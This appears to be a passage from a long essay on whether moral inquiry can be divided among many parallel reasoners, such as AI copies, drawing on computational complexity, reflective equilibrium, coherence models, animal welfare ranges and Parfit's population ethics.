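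Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in 2019, 15 years early, after running an ordinary PC processor for three and a half years at over 700,000 squarings a second. A team led by Simon Peffers needed two months, using a new squaring method on specialised hardware. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest says that nobody has found a way round the 80 trillion squarings, and that only the time each one takes has fallen. Few people may have tried, so this is limited evidence that no shortcut exists, but the time saved came from faster squarings.

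### Working ahead on every possible answer

Instead of waiting for an answer, workers can prepare for every possible one. Suppose an inquiry has ten steps, each with three possible answers, and each question depends on all the answers before it. One worker takes the first question, three take the possible versions of the second, nine take those of the third, and 19,683 take those of the tenth. Once they have all finished, someone follows the answers from the first question to the last. The ten steps take about as long as one, but covering all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of answers takes 29,524 workers, and only ten of them do work that anyone uses.

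The number of copies needed to work ahead grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Twenty steps make about 3.5 billion branches, and 10 billion copies could work ahead on 21 steps at most. Ten times as many copies would add only about two steps, so if effective computing power grew tenfold a year, as the Google DeepMind report projected, copies could work ahead about two more steps each year.

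Reasoners can still save some time on long chains by working ahead in blocks. The same 29,524 workers could cut a thousand-step inquiry to about a hundred rounds by handling ten steps at a time. If people could predict each answer correctly 90% of the time, ten workers could instead start on all ten steps of a block at once, each assuming the predicted answers to the earlier steps. All of their work would be usable about 39% of the time.

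The number of workers needed also falls sharply if each question depends only on the answer just before it. Each later question then has only three versions, so 28 workers can prepare all ten steps. Greenlaw and colleagues describe the same effect in computers. When a computation carries little information forward, one group of processors can start on the second half by trying every state the first half might end in.

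For computations in general, no available method does much better. The methods that Greenlaw and colleagues survey can cut a computation of *T* steps to roughly √*T* or *T*/log *T*, depending on the type of machine, but the number of processors they need grows exponentially. One such method works out what the machine would do over √*T* steps from every possible state, then combines the results it needs. Reducing 10,000 steps to a few hundred in this way would take roughly 10³⁰ processors or more.

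### Steps that nobody can foresee in ethics

The limit set by serial depth applies to ethics as much as to computing, but P-completeness is much less informative about ethics. It describes how solving time grows with input size, and a question such as whether it is wrong to eat octopus does not come in increasing sizes.

The theory also concerns exact answers and worst cases, and particular cases can be much easier. For example, finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints is P-complete, but the version with only two variables has a fast parallel solution. Moral inquirers may also accept an answer that is roughly right. The charts behind these results have no loops, whereas someone seeking reflective equilibrium may go back and change a belief that later steps relied on.

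Extra workers could not work ahead on a moral step if nobody could list its possible results beforehand and each result led to a different next question. Revising a principle to meet an objection sometimes seems to be like this. Someone who starts from "save the most lives" and then considers a surgeon who could kill one patient and use his organs to save five might adopt the principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means. That principle faces a new objection. An ambulance driver can reach five injured people in time only by running over a man lying in the road. She would not be using him, yet running him over seems wrong. If the person had chosen "never kill" instead, the next problem might have been self-defence. Other reasoners can look for objections to both principles at once, but only if somebody has already thought of both, and the best revision may be a distinction that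 nobody has listed.

A million copies could, however, each propose a different principle and test it against the same cases. Rivest and colleagues rejected an early design for their puzzle that required the solver to try every possible key to a code, because *N* computers can search the keys *N* times faster. More workers could speed up moral inquiry in the same way if a newcomer could recognise a good principle on seeing it. But if recognising it depends on having worked through the failed versions, every newcomer would have to work through them too, unless they were a copy of someone who had.

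Moral steps are probably easier to anticipate than squarings. In the puzzle, an approximate intermediate remainder is useless because nearby numbers soon lead to unrelated remainders. Similar moral conclusions often raise similar questions, so a rough guess at an argument's conclusion lets other people start useful work before the argument is finished.

Some steps depend on events outside anyone's reasoning, such as how people respond to an argument, or what a community learns by living under a new rule about who may own a digital mind. Reasoners can try to predict these things, but if they need the actual result, neither more copies nor faster ones will shorten the wait. If one of the five serial years in the earlier example were spent waiting for such results, the reflection would still take about a year and two weeks with the other four years running a hundred times faster.

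## Whether moral beliefs can be justified one at a time

In reflective equilibrium, people adjust each of their moral beliefs to fit the others, and no belief is final until the rest are. Many philosophers think moral beliefs can only be justified this way. If so, it is hard to see how a million reasoners could each settle a different moral question independently.

### The argument from holism

Nelson Goodman proposed reflective equilibrium to explain what justifies rules of inference, and Rawls later brought it into ethics, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* Goodman thought that people keep a rule of logic because it yields inferences they accept, and accept an inference because it follows a rule they want to keep. When a rule and an inference conflict, they have to change the rule or reject the inference.

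In a 1974 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls writes that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, from particular situations up to abstract conditions on any moral view. This makes the process harder to divide than it would be if judgements about cases came first and principles only had to match them, because there is no set of basic judgements for one team to finish before the next starts.

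In 1979 Norman Daniels argued for a wider equilibrium, in which principles and judgements must also fit with background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what morality does for a society. For instance, someone might come to think that a prisoner of eighty is not in any deep sense the same person as the twenty-year-old who committed the crime. She would then have to reconsider her views on punishment.

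The best-known argument of this kind outside ethics is in W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which attacked reductionism, the belief that each meaningful statement has its own equivalent in terms of immediate experience. Quine held that experience tests our beliefs as a group, so a failed prediction shows that some belief is wrong but not which one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, looked for an unknown planet and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they again looked for an unknown planet, but this time Newton's laws were wrong. Similarly, someone who believes both that the right act always saves the most lives and that the surgeon must not kill his visitor has only her other beliefs to help her decide which one to give up.

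Holism about justification is the view that a moral belief gets its justification from its fit with many others, and not on its own. The case against dividing the work goes like this:

1. A moral belief gets its justification from its fit with a person's other beliefs.
2. Whether she should accept it therefore depends on which of the others she accepts, and whether she should accept those depends partly on it.
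3. So nobody who looks at one belief alone can tell whether she should accept it.
4. So a group of reasoners cannot settle her beliefs by taking one each.

The fourth step follows only if the reasoners work in isolation. Reasoners who take one belief each can still share their conclusions so far and revise them as reports come in. How well this works depends on how much they have to report and how many rounds they need, and the argument establishes neither.

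### Beliefs that might stand alone

Foundationalists hold that some moral claims have justification that doesn't come from other beliefs. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), looked for self-evident axioms and accepted one that says one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. Michael Huemer, in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), argues more generally that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubt. On his view, if it seems to her unjust to punish someone for a crime he didn't commit, she can be justified in believing so without a theory of punishment.

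Sidgwick and Huemer both still give other beliefs some role in justifying a moral belief. Sidgwick set four tests for an axiom. Its terms must be clear, it must seem self-evident on careful reflection, it must be consistent with the other axioms, and people equally able to judge must not disagree with it. One reasoner could apply the first two to a single axiom, but the last two require comparisons with other axioms and other people's judgments. Huemer's condition also requires a search for grounds for doubt. Searches like these are easy to divide among many reasoners, since a thousand of them can look in different places and only one has to find something.

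In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several separate duties, including keeping promises, repairing harm one has done, showing gratitude and not injuring others. He thought reflective people could recognise each of these without deriving it from anything deeper. Different reasoners could each take one duty from his list and work out what it requires. However, Ross had no general ranking for cases in which the duties conflict, and he thought people had to judge each such case as a whole, without certainty.

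If foundationalists are right, reasoners could examine the starting points of ethics separately. The rest of the inquiry might still be deep, because anyone deriving a long series of conclusions from a few axioms has to establish each one before using it to derive the next.

### Considerations that change with context

Ross's duties are what philosophers now call contributory principles. A contributory principle about promises implies that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though other features may outweigh it. An absolute principle would imply that breaking a promise is always wrong overall. Jonathan Dancy denies that moral thinking depends on either kind of principle, because he thinks a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third.

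Dancy also uses the word "holism", but for a view about reasons. He gives two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. If an act is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest if the law wrongly interferes in private life.

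Holism about reasons is a view about what makes acts right or wrong, while holism about justification is a view about what justifies moral beliefs. The two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. A utilitarian might think that a given amount of pain counts equally in every case, and defend this view by arguing that it fits well with everything else she believes. A follower of Dancy might think that cruelty matters differently in different cases, and still hold that she can see directly that a particular act is wrong.

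Philosophers often test whether a feature matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels, for example, imagined a man who drowns his cousin and another who finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. The second man seems no better than the first, and Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan raised a related objection in *The additive fallacy* (1988), arguing that such comparisons assume a feature adds the same amount to the moral total wherever it appears.

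Whether the features of an act interact matters a great deal for dividing up the work. Suppose ten features, each present or absent, can bear on whether an act is right. If Kagan's opponents are right that features add up without interacting, ten reasoners could each find the weight of one feature from a single pair of cases. If features can interact in any way, reasoners have to judge all 1,024 combinations, but 1,024 of them could still work in parallel, each on one complete case. Interaction therefore adds to the total work but not to its serial depth, provided that each reasoner can judge a complete case.

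Campbell Brown doubts that additivity rules out much. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) explains that Kant thought it better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, and the reverse for a vicious person. Suppose a virtuous person scores 3 if happy and 1 if unhappy, while a vicious person scores 0 if happy and 2 if unhappy. Happiness adds 2 points for the virtuous person and subtracts 2 for the vicious one, so its value does not look additive.

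Brown shows that the values of the parts can still add up to the value of the whole if the parts are chosen carefully. Suppose the fact that a person is not both virtuous and happy has a value of −1, that she is not both virtuous and unhappy has a value of 1, that she is not both vicious and happy has a value of 2, and that she is not both vicious and unhappy has a value of 0. Only the last three facts are true of a virtuous and happy person, and their values add up to the correct total of 3. The totals for the other three cases are also correct. But nobody could have found these four values without first scoring the four complete cases, so this kind of additivity doesn't help anyone who wants to divide the work.

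Dancy thinks people learn from experience to judge whole cases. He compares this to learning the word "and", which has many uses that no single definition covers. People who disagree about a hard case can compare it with simpler ones, though they can't assume that a feature will count in the same way in both. The skill of judging cases probably takes a long time to learn, but an AI system that had learned it could share it with its copies through forking.

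Particularists like Dancy hold that no finite rule can capture when a feature gives a reason, and that none can capture how the reasons in a case combine. Berker (2007) argues that anyone who accepts both claims has no coherent notion of a reason left. If he is right, a finite rule can capture at least one of the two, and one reasoner could in principle pass that rule on to another.

### Adjusting every belief at once

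Finding beliefs that fit together is partly a computing problem. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) formulate it exactly for ethics, law, science and perception. In ethics, the elements are principles and judgements. A positive constraint connects two elements that support each other, and is satisfied when both are accepted or both are rejected. A negative constraint connects two elements that conflict, and is satisfied when one is accepted and the other rejected. Each constraint has a weight, and the task is to accept or reject every element so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

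Checking every combination quickly becomes infeasible, because 100 beliefs can be accepted or rejected in about 1.27 × 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the most coherent combination is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. The proof concerns the amount of work required in the worst case. It doesn't show that one long line of thought has an advantage over many parallel ones, since a single thinker with a thousand years would face the same 10³⁰ combinations, and the work of checking them can be divided perfectly among many thinkers.

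A person might instead consider her beliefs one at a time, accepting or rejecting each according to which fits better with her earlier decisions. This is quick, but the result depends on the order in which she considers them. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe two rival hypotheses, one of which explains more than the other. Someone who considers the weaker one first will accept it, then reject the stronger one because the two conflict. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people may reason somewhat like this when memory and attention are limited. A reasoner who thinks for longer but never revisits her earlier decisions would make the same mistake.

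Their preferred method adjusts all beliefs together. They build a network with a unit for each belief, join supporting beliefs with links that raise each other's activity, and join conflicting beliefs with links that lower it. All units start at nearly zero. On each cycle, every unit updates based on its neighbours' activity in the previous cycle, until nothing changes. They accept the beliefs whose units end up above a threshold.

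Every network they describe settled in fewer than 200 cycles. The largest had more than 400 units and over 10,000 links, and larger networks needed hardly any more cycles than small ones. If 400 people each updated one unit and took an hour per cycle, 200 cycles would take 80,000 hours of work, but the longest chain of dependent steps would be 200 hours, or just over eight days of continuous work.

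A network is not guaranteed to settle, or to settle on the best answer. But Thagard and Verbeurgt also tested a slower method that always satisfies at least 87.8% of the weight that the best answer would, and its results were equivalent to the network's except for ties. None of these tests was on a moral problem.

These networks provide the strongest reply to the argument from holism. The standing of every belief depends on the others, as the holist requires, yet hundreds of workers can share the work of evaluating them as long as they exchange messages on every cycle. Thagard and Verbeurgt make a similar point in response to the old complaint that coherence is circular. They answer that the beliefs don't support one another in sequence, because the method evaluates them all at once.

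The workers do need to know which beliefs support or conflict with which, and in ethics most of the labour is finding that out, such as whether "never use a person merely as a means" supports a verdict about the ambulance driver. Separate reasoners could assess separate pairs, but Thagard and Verbeurgt note that their method can't handle three or more beliefs that are inconsistent only as a group. Each worker would also know only about one belief and its neighbours, so none would have any moral understanding of the result.

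Under this definition, someone who swaps the two sides, accepting everything she rejected and rejecting everything she accepted, satisfies exactly the same constraints. Coherence alone therefore can't distinguish a moral outlook from its opposite, however long or widely anyone thinks. Thagard and Verbeurgt deal with this kind of worry by favouring some elements from the start, while still letting the others overrule them. In science the favoured elements are observations and experimental results. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that the problem is worse in ethics, where it isn't obvious what could vindicate, for example, the judgement that people may eat some animals but not one another. A foundationalist might say that this is why ethics needs beliefs like Sidgwick's axioms.

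### Twenty commitments

How much is lost by dividing a moral outlook depends on which of its beliefs constrain one another. Suppose a woman wants to decide, for each of twenty animals ranked from the oyster to the chimpanzee, whether it is wrong to eat it. She leans towards yes or no on each animal, sometimes strongly, and thinks that neighbours in the ranking should get the same answer unless her leanings are strongly against it. She scores a set of twenty answers by adding points for every leaning it respects and every pair of neighbours it treats alike.

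Twenty animals give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets. About a million copies of her could each score one set and compare the results. Ten billion copies could do the same for 33 animals, and each further animal would double the number of copies needed.

But she can find the best set without any copies, because only neighbours constrain each other. She begins with the oyster and the next animal, say the mussel. For each of the two answers about the mussel, she finds the oyster answer that fits it best and writes down the score. She can then forget the oyster, because it affects the remaining animals only through the mussel. Each of the nineteen moves along the ranking involves four combinations, which makes 76 in total. With two scores to start and two totals to compare at the end, she needs about 80 steps.

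Other people can shorten this chain too. Nineteen helpers each take a pair of neighbours in the ranking and score its four combinations of answers in a table. They then merge the tables for adjoining stretches of the ranking. Each merged table shows the best score for each combination of answers at the two ends of its stretch. Nineteen tables become ten, then five, three, two and one, so five rounds of merging are enough. The helpers do more work in total than she would have done alone, as Brent's two teams did.

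Most moral beliefs don't form a chain, but they may form clusters. Suppose nine of the twenty commitments concern only animals, nine concern only medicine, and two, including "any being that can suffer has moral standing", concern both. Each shared commitment can be accepted or rejected, so the pair has four possible settings. One team finds the best answers about animals under each setting and reports four scores. Another team does the same for medicine. Somebody then adds the two scores for each setting and picks the setting with the highest total.

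| Shared commitments | Commitments of its own in each cluster | Combinations checked by both teams together | Scores in each team's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8,192 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 65,536 | 1,024 |
| 18 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 |

The last column shows the size of the interface, which Wentworth considered scarce. With *k* shared commitments, each team has to report 2*ᵏ* scores, and by the last row dividing the work saves nothing. The teams never need to talk while they work, even though every commitment in one cluster may indirectly affect every commitment in the other.

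Holism leaves open how densely moral beliefs constrain one another, which affects how much moral deliberation can be done in parallel. Quine himself thought some surprises would lead us to revise only a belief about brick houses on Elm Street and hardly affect the rest. Moral beliefs might be similar. If ten basic commitments linked a thousand otherwise separate areas of ethics, each area could be worked out under every combination of accepting or rejecting the ten. That would make 1,024,000 jobs, about one for each of a million AI copies. But if most beliefs bear directly on most others, as may happen in population ethics, the work can't be divided this way. Nobody seems to have mapped a real person's moral beliefs well enough to tell.

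The method also needs reasoners who can work from assumptions they reject. A copy that finds it obvious that animals matter would have to work out the most coherent ethics for someone who thinks they don't. It could probably trace the logical consequences of that view, but its intuitions about particular cases might still come from the belief it was supposed to set aside.

### Simulated reflective equilibrium

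Thagard and Verbeurgt treat principles and judgements as the same kind of thing, whereas Rawls and Goodman describe people going back and forth between the two. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model of this back-and-forth. The simulated person has a set of commitments and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. Both the commitments and the principles come from a fixed list of sentences whose logical relations are known.

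Her position scores higher when the theory implies her commitments and little else, when it derives a lot from few principles, and when her commitments stay close to those she began with. In the main simulations, these three criteria counted for 35%, 55% and 10% of the score. She first picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes.

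Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops. They tried the process on seven sentences. Two of these were rival principles, each of which implied three of the other sentences and the denial of one. In one run, the person began by accepting the second principle and three judgements that the first would explain, one of which contradicted the second principle. In the end, she replaced the second principle with the first.

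They then ran 500 random starting points. In 95% of them, the person reached a position with the highest available score, and in about 71% of all runs she did so with a theory that implied exactly her commitments. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% reached the highest score. The other runs stopped early because each step changes only one half of the position, and sometimes only changing both at once would have improved it.

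The process is serial in that each step waits for the one before, but the chains in these examples were short. The longest one that Beisbart and colleagues set out in detail took six steps, and the last two only confirmed that nothing more would change. Almost all the work is within the steps, where the person compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments. If she can accept, deny or leave open each of seven sentences, there are at most 2,187 sets, and with twenty sentences there are about 3.5 billion. Helpers could share these comparisons. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that no real person revises her views so thoroughly, and suggest a variant in which she changes at most one commitment at a time. Each step would then take much less work, but she would probably need more steps.

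One of their examples shows how breadth can reveal a tie that a single line of thought might miss. The person starts with five judgements, some suiting one principle and some the other, and two final positions score equally well. The program breaks ties at random, so a single reasoner would reach one position and might never learn about the other. Of a million copies starting from the same judgements, about half should reach each position, and they would discover the tie as soon as they compared results.

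People who each reach their own reflective equilibrium would not come to agree by comparing notes. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community in which every member is certain to reach an equilibrium. Even under many constraints on how the members deliberated, the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. This is a problem for any plan to have many AI systems reflect separately and then adopt whatever they agree on, even if each system thought for a thousand years.

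Beisbart and colleagues also fix the list of sentences at the start, so the simulated person can choose among principles but never thinks of a new one. If one of the teams in the clusters example replaced a shared commitment with a new principle, the other team's report would not cover it, and that team would have to go back to work.

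## Three moral questions taken apart

Nobody seems to have mapped a whole moral outlook, but researchers have worked through some particular moral questions closely enough for us to see where they come apart. Picture a coordinator with a question to answer and as many capable helpers as she wants. Before she hands out a part of it, she can ask three things:

- Can a helper answer this part without knowing the whole question?
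- Will the answer change how she should put the other parts?
- Will the answer fit in a short report?

Dividing a question among helpers saves little if each of them needs the whole question to do their part. If one answer changes the other parts, the helpers have to wait for one another and the work becomes serial. If their reports are long, whoever reads them still has to do most of the thinking. Asking whether a house has a park within walking distance raises none of these problems, but moral questions vary a great deal in how many they raise.

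### Hens or shrimp

A charity could spend its money getting hens out of cages or improving conditions on shrimp farms, and it wants to do the most good. The obvious split is into five factors:

good done = number of animals × how long the change lasts × how much better off each one is × probability that the animal is sentient × moral weight.

A sentient animal can have pleasant or painful experiences. Moral weight converts a change in that animal's welfare into human terms.

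The research organisation Rethink Priorities worked on the last two factors for eleven farmed species between 2021 and 2022, and the philosopher Bob Fischer wrote up the results. The project measures moral weight by an animal's welfare range, which is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel at any one time, as a share of the human range. In Fischer's illustration, a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. A hen in a conventional cage is about half as badly off as she could be, at −2.5, and a cage-free hen is at −1.25. Going cage-free gains a hen 1.25 points, which is 2.5% of the distance from neutral to a healthy human life. A year of that improvement counts as much as 0.025 years of healthy human life.

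No instrument measures how intense a hen's feelings are, so Rethink Priorities looked for traits that might go along with intensity. One was reversal learning, the ability to stop doing what used to bring a reward and switch to something else. The researchers surveyed over 90 traits in eleven species, which makes about a thousand small questions, such as whether crayfish are capable of reversal learning. A specialist can answer such a question with "lean yes", "lean no" or "unknown" without knowing its purpose, so the work was easy to divide. Many answers were "unknown", and the researchers rarely found evidence that an animal lacked a trait, so the survey may overstate the capacities of some species.

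Combining the traits gave a median welfare range of 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp. Suppose the charity can help 1,000 hens for a year or 20,000 shrimp for six months, and each animal gains a quarter of the distance between neutral and its worst state. At the medians, helping the hens is worth 83 healthy human years and helping the shrimp is worth 77.5. But the estimates for shrimp run from 0 at the 5th percentile to 1.149 at the 95th, so helping them could be worth anywhere from nothing to about 2,900 years. The number of animals and the length of the project are easy to find out, so they add little uncertainty by comparison.

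The five factors overlap. The published ranges already include the probability of sentience, so a coordinator who multiplied them by another helper's probability would count it twice. If that helper thought shrimp had a 40% chance of being sentient, the figure for shrimp would wrongly fall from 77.5 years to 31. The ranges also adjust for the possibility that animals with faster vision experience more per second, and a helper working on duration might sensibly have made the same adjustment. A sentence of instruction to each helper prevents both errors.

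The theory of welfare is harder to confine to one part of the question. Rethink Priorities assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. That assumption determines which traits are relevant to the welfare range and affects the helper who measures how much better off a cage-free hen is. If a caged hen cannot dust-bathe but doesn't feel the lack, a hedonist records no loss, while someone who thinks animals fare well by living naturally does. Even the head count depends on theory, because some have proposed that a single brain may contain several conscious subjects. The project considered that idea and left it out.

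Helpers also have to agree on where zero is. If a hen's welfare ran from −9 to 1, her range would still be a tenth of a human's, but moving her a quarter of the way from her worst state to neutral would gain 2.25 points instead of 1.25. With the human scale unchanged, the year would be worth 0.045 healthy human years. The total could therefore be wrong even if the two helpers who estimated the range and the improvement both worked carefully.

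The remedy is the one that worked for clusters of beliefs. Each helper answers once under every theory on a short list, and the coordinator keeps each theory's answers separate, so three theories give three totals to compare. Rethink Priorities estimates that giving up hedonism might cut its figures for animals by about two-thirds, but not by much more. Somebody still has to decide how much to trust each theory, and more helpers may not make that small but difficult question easier.

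Some problems appear only when results are compared, so a specialist who scored only one species could not notice them. The median for bees, 0.071, is higher than the median for salmon, 0.056. The researchers find this implausible but left it unchanged because they had no principled way to correct it. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium might take the ranking as a reason to change the method, which could reopen many of the thousand small questions.

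The charity can't work out how likely the shrimp are to come out ahead from a single number or a range for each species, because the estimates for hens and shrimp rest on the same assumptions. If the method exaggerates one, it probably exaggerates the other. The helpers would need to send their models, or at least say which assumptions their figures share. Separate people can still work on most of this question, as long as the coordinator settles the shared assumptions before they start.

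### Twice as many people, slightly worse off

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1986) sets out a puzzle he had published two years earlier in *Reasons and Persons*. It uses three possible worlds, to which this report adds numbers. A life with welfare below 0 is not worth living.

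| World | Who lives there | Total welfare (billions × level) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same, and another 10 billion at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 billion people at 75 | 1,500 | 75 |

A coordinator could give each comparison to a different helper. The helper comparing A with A+ will probably say that A+ is no worse, because the extra people have lives worth living and their existence harms nobody. In Parfit's example, the two groups live on opposite sides of an Atlantic that no one has crossed, so the inequality doesn't result from injustice. The helper comparing A+ with B will probably say that B is better, since half the people lose 25 points, the other half gain 35, and everyone ends up equal. Denying this seems to require believing that the best-off matter most.

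The last helper compares A with B directly. B has twice as many people, but all of them are worse off than anyone in A, and most people think B is worse.

These answers can't all be right. If B were worse than A, then A+, which is worse than B, would be worse than A too. Parfit called this inconsistency the mere addition paradox. Yet each helper understood its comparison, needed nothing from the others, and could report its answer in one word.

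Parfit thought it would be cheating to choose the claim about A+ as the one to reject merely because it conflicts with the other two, since someone could say the same against each of them. He held that we can reject it only if we find it believable, without considering the rest of the argument, that the extra people should never have lived. This seems to favor isolated judges, but a holist about justification would disagree. On that view, a conflict is itself evidence against the beliefs involved and counts most against the one with least support elsewhere, so only someone who knows all three answers could weigh it.

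Applying the same steps to B adds 20 billion people at a welfare level of 30, then levels everyone at 56.25. Each round doubles the population, cuts welfare by a quarter and raises the total by half. After sixteen rounds, counting from A, there are 655 trillion people at a welfare level of about 1. Parfit called the claim that such a world would be better than A the repugnant conclusion. He imagined lives with no suffering and nothing good except "muzak and potatoes".

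Repeating the step takes some care, because "not worse than" doesn't chain together as "better than" does. If B is hard to compare with either A or C, then A can be not worse than B, and B not worse than C, even though A is plainly worse than C. Parfit therefore gave a second argument in which every step is an improvement. When the extra people are added, everyone who would have existed anyway also becomes slightly better off. Each later change harms the best-off people a little and benefits an equally large, worse-off group much more.

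Broome's *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* (2025) found a gap in a different version, which Parfit published in 2016. Its premise is that for any population, some larger one with slightly lower welfare would be better. Parfit assumed that repeating this step must lead down to lives barely worth living, but the losses may shrink. If welfare falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, and each later fall is half the one before, it never reaches 50.

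The error is to swap the order of "for every" and "there is." For every population there may be some small loss that extra numbers can make up, but it doesn't follow that there is one small loss that extra numbers can make up in every population. Broome doubts that people can tell these claims apart by intuition, so a helper who approves the premise may not know which one they have approved. His objection doesn't resolve the mere addition paradox, because each round of that argument cuts welfare by a quarter, and anyone who wants to avoid the final conclusion has to say which round to refuse.

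Other philosophers had spent years answering the 2016 argument. Parfit himself suggested that some comparisons between populations are imprecise, and Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz gave this idea more structure in 2022. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, replied that this way of avoiding the repugnant conclusion has serious drawbacks, and that a different sequence argument reaches the conclusion from weaker assumptions. Broome thinks the 2016 argument was invalid. If he is right, a line of work in which each paper depended on the last carried a mistake forward for nine years, and a few independent readers checking the 2016 paper might have made much of that work unnecessary.

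### Conditions that conflict only together

The paradox might show only that Parfit chose his cases badly. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, rules this out for a large class of theories by proving that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions, each of which looks hard to reject. In rough terms:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that one is better.
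- **Non-extreme priority.** For some number of people, letting them have excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as a slight gain for one other person.
- **Non-elitism.** A slight loss to one of the best-off is acceptable if it lifts enough worse-off people to nearly the same level.
- **Weak non-sadism.** Some number of terrible lives is so bad that adding any number of good lives, however slightly good, is at least as good as adding those.
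- **Weak quality addition.** Adding some number of excellent lives to a population is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The proof arranges five worlds in a ring. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the three lowest levels at which life is worth living.

| World | Who lives there | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many people with excellent lives, some with terrible ones | Non-extreme priority, applied many times |
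| 2 | Fewer people with excellent lives, everyone else at level 3 | Weak quality addition, with non-extreme priority |
| 3 | A vast population, all at level 3 | Egalitarian dominance, which makes it strictly better |
| 4 | Equally many people, all at level 1 or 2 | Non-elitism, applied many times |
| 5 | Equally many people, as many with excellent lives as in World 1 and the rest at level 1 | Weak non-sadism, which leads back to World 1 |

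Following the ring round from World 3, we find that World 3 is better than itself.

Five judges who each considered one condition would miss the conflict. Each would approve a claim that some number of lives is enough, without having to name the number. The conflict depends on choosing the numbers in order. Arrhenius starts with how many terrible lives it takes for weak non-sadism to hold. That number determines how many excellent lives are needed to outweigh them, which helps determine how many more are needed in the next comparison, and so on. The size of the vast population is chosen last. The chain is short, but each step depends on earlier ones, and someone has to follow it with all five conditions in mind.

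Checking the proof is much easier to divide up. Arrhenius splits it into four lemmas, and a different reader could verify each one. The readers would need to follow the algebra but wouldn't need to know any ethics.

Finding the conditions took longer. Parfit's informal paradox appeared in 1984, Yew-Kwang Ng gave an informal proof of a similar result in 1989, and Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson published a formal one in 1991. All three relied on the premise that a good theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion. Several philosophers, including J. L. Mackie and R. M. Hare in the 1980s, had answered that we should accept it. In 2003 Arrhenius responded with a version that required a theory to avoid only a worse result, in which a crowd with barely good lives, together with any number of people in agony, is better than a population whose lives are all excellent. That version still relied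 on a disputed principle about adding people, and the 2011 theorem replaced it. In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Carlson (2015) considers Arrhenius's theorems the most impressive of their kind because they use more compelling conditions and need less precise measurement of welfare.

Nobody could have answered the reply to Parfit before someone made it, so part of this history was serial. But it had only about half a dozen steps in 27 years. Most of that time probably went on other things, and a team of fast reasoners might have gone through the same steps quickly. They could also have tried thousands of sets of conditions at once, a task well suited to parallel work. Deciding which conditions are compelling would still have taken judgement.

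Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and that perhaps no moral theory is justifiable if consistency is required. He argues that abandoning the transitivity of "better than" doesn't help, because he can restate the problem in terms of what people ought to choose, and then every available choice is forbidden. The known ways to avoid the problem have problems of their own. For example, judging populations by average welfare blocks the step from A to A+. But as the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out, it also ranks one life of constant torture as worse than millions of lives that are only slightly less terrible.

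In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists, including Ord, MacAskill, Broome and Ng, state that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that the conclusion should no longer dominate the field. They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion, and they disagree about why it should matter less. Some think intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning, or think the conclusion makes no difference to any choice people could face. Each signatory accepts at least one of the arguments in the statement, and some reject others.

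A coordinator could fit what the signatories agree on into a paragraph, but their reasons differ and would lead to different theories. The statement also shows how the result of one inquiry can change the question for everyone else. Many philosophers had asked which theory avoids the repugnant conclusion, and the signatories think that was the wrong question. Parfit himself moved partway toward this view. In a paper published in 2017, he called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because a strong argument can have an implausible conclusion and still be right.

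### The mother who looked again

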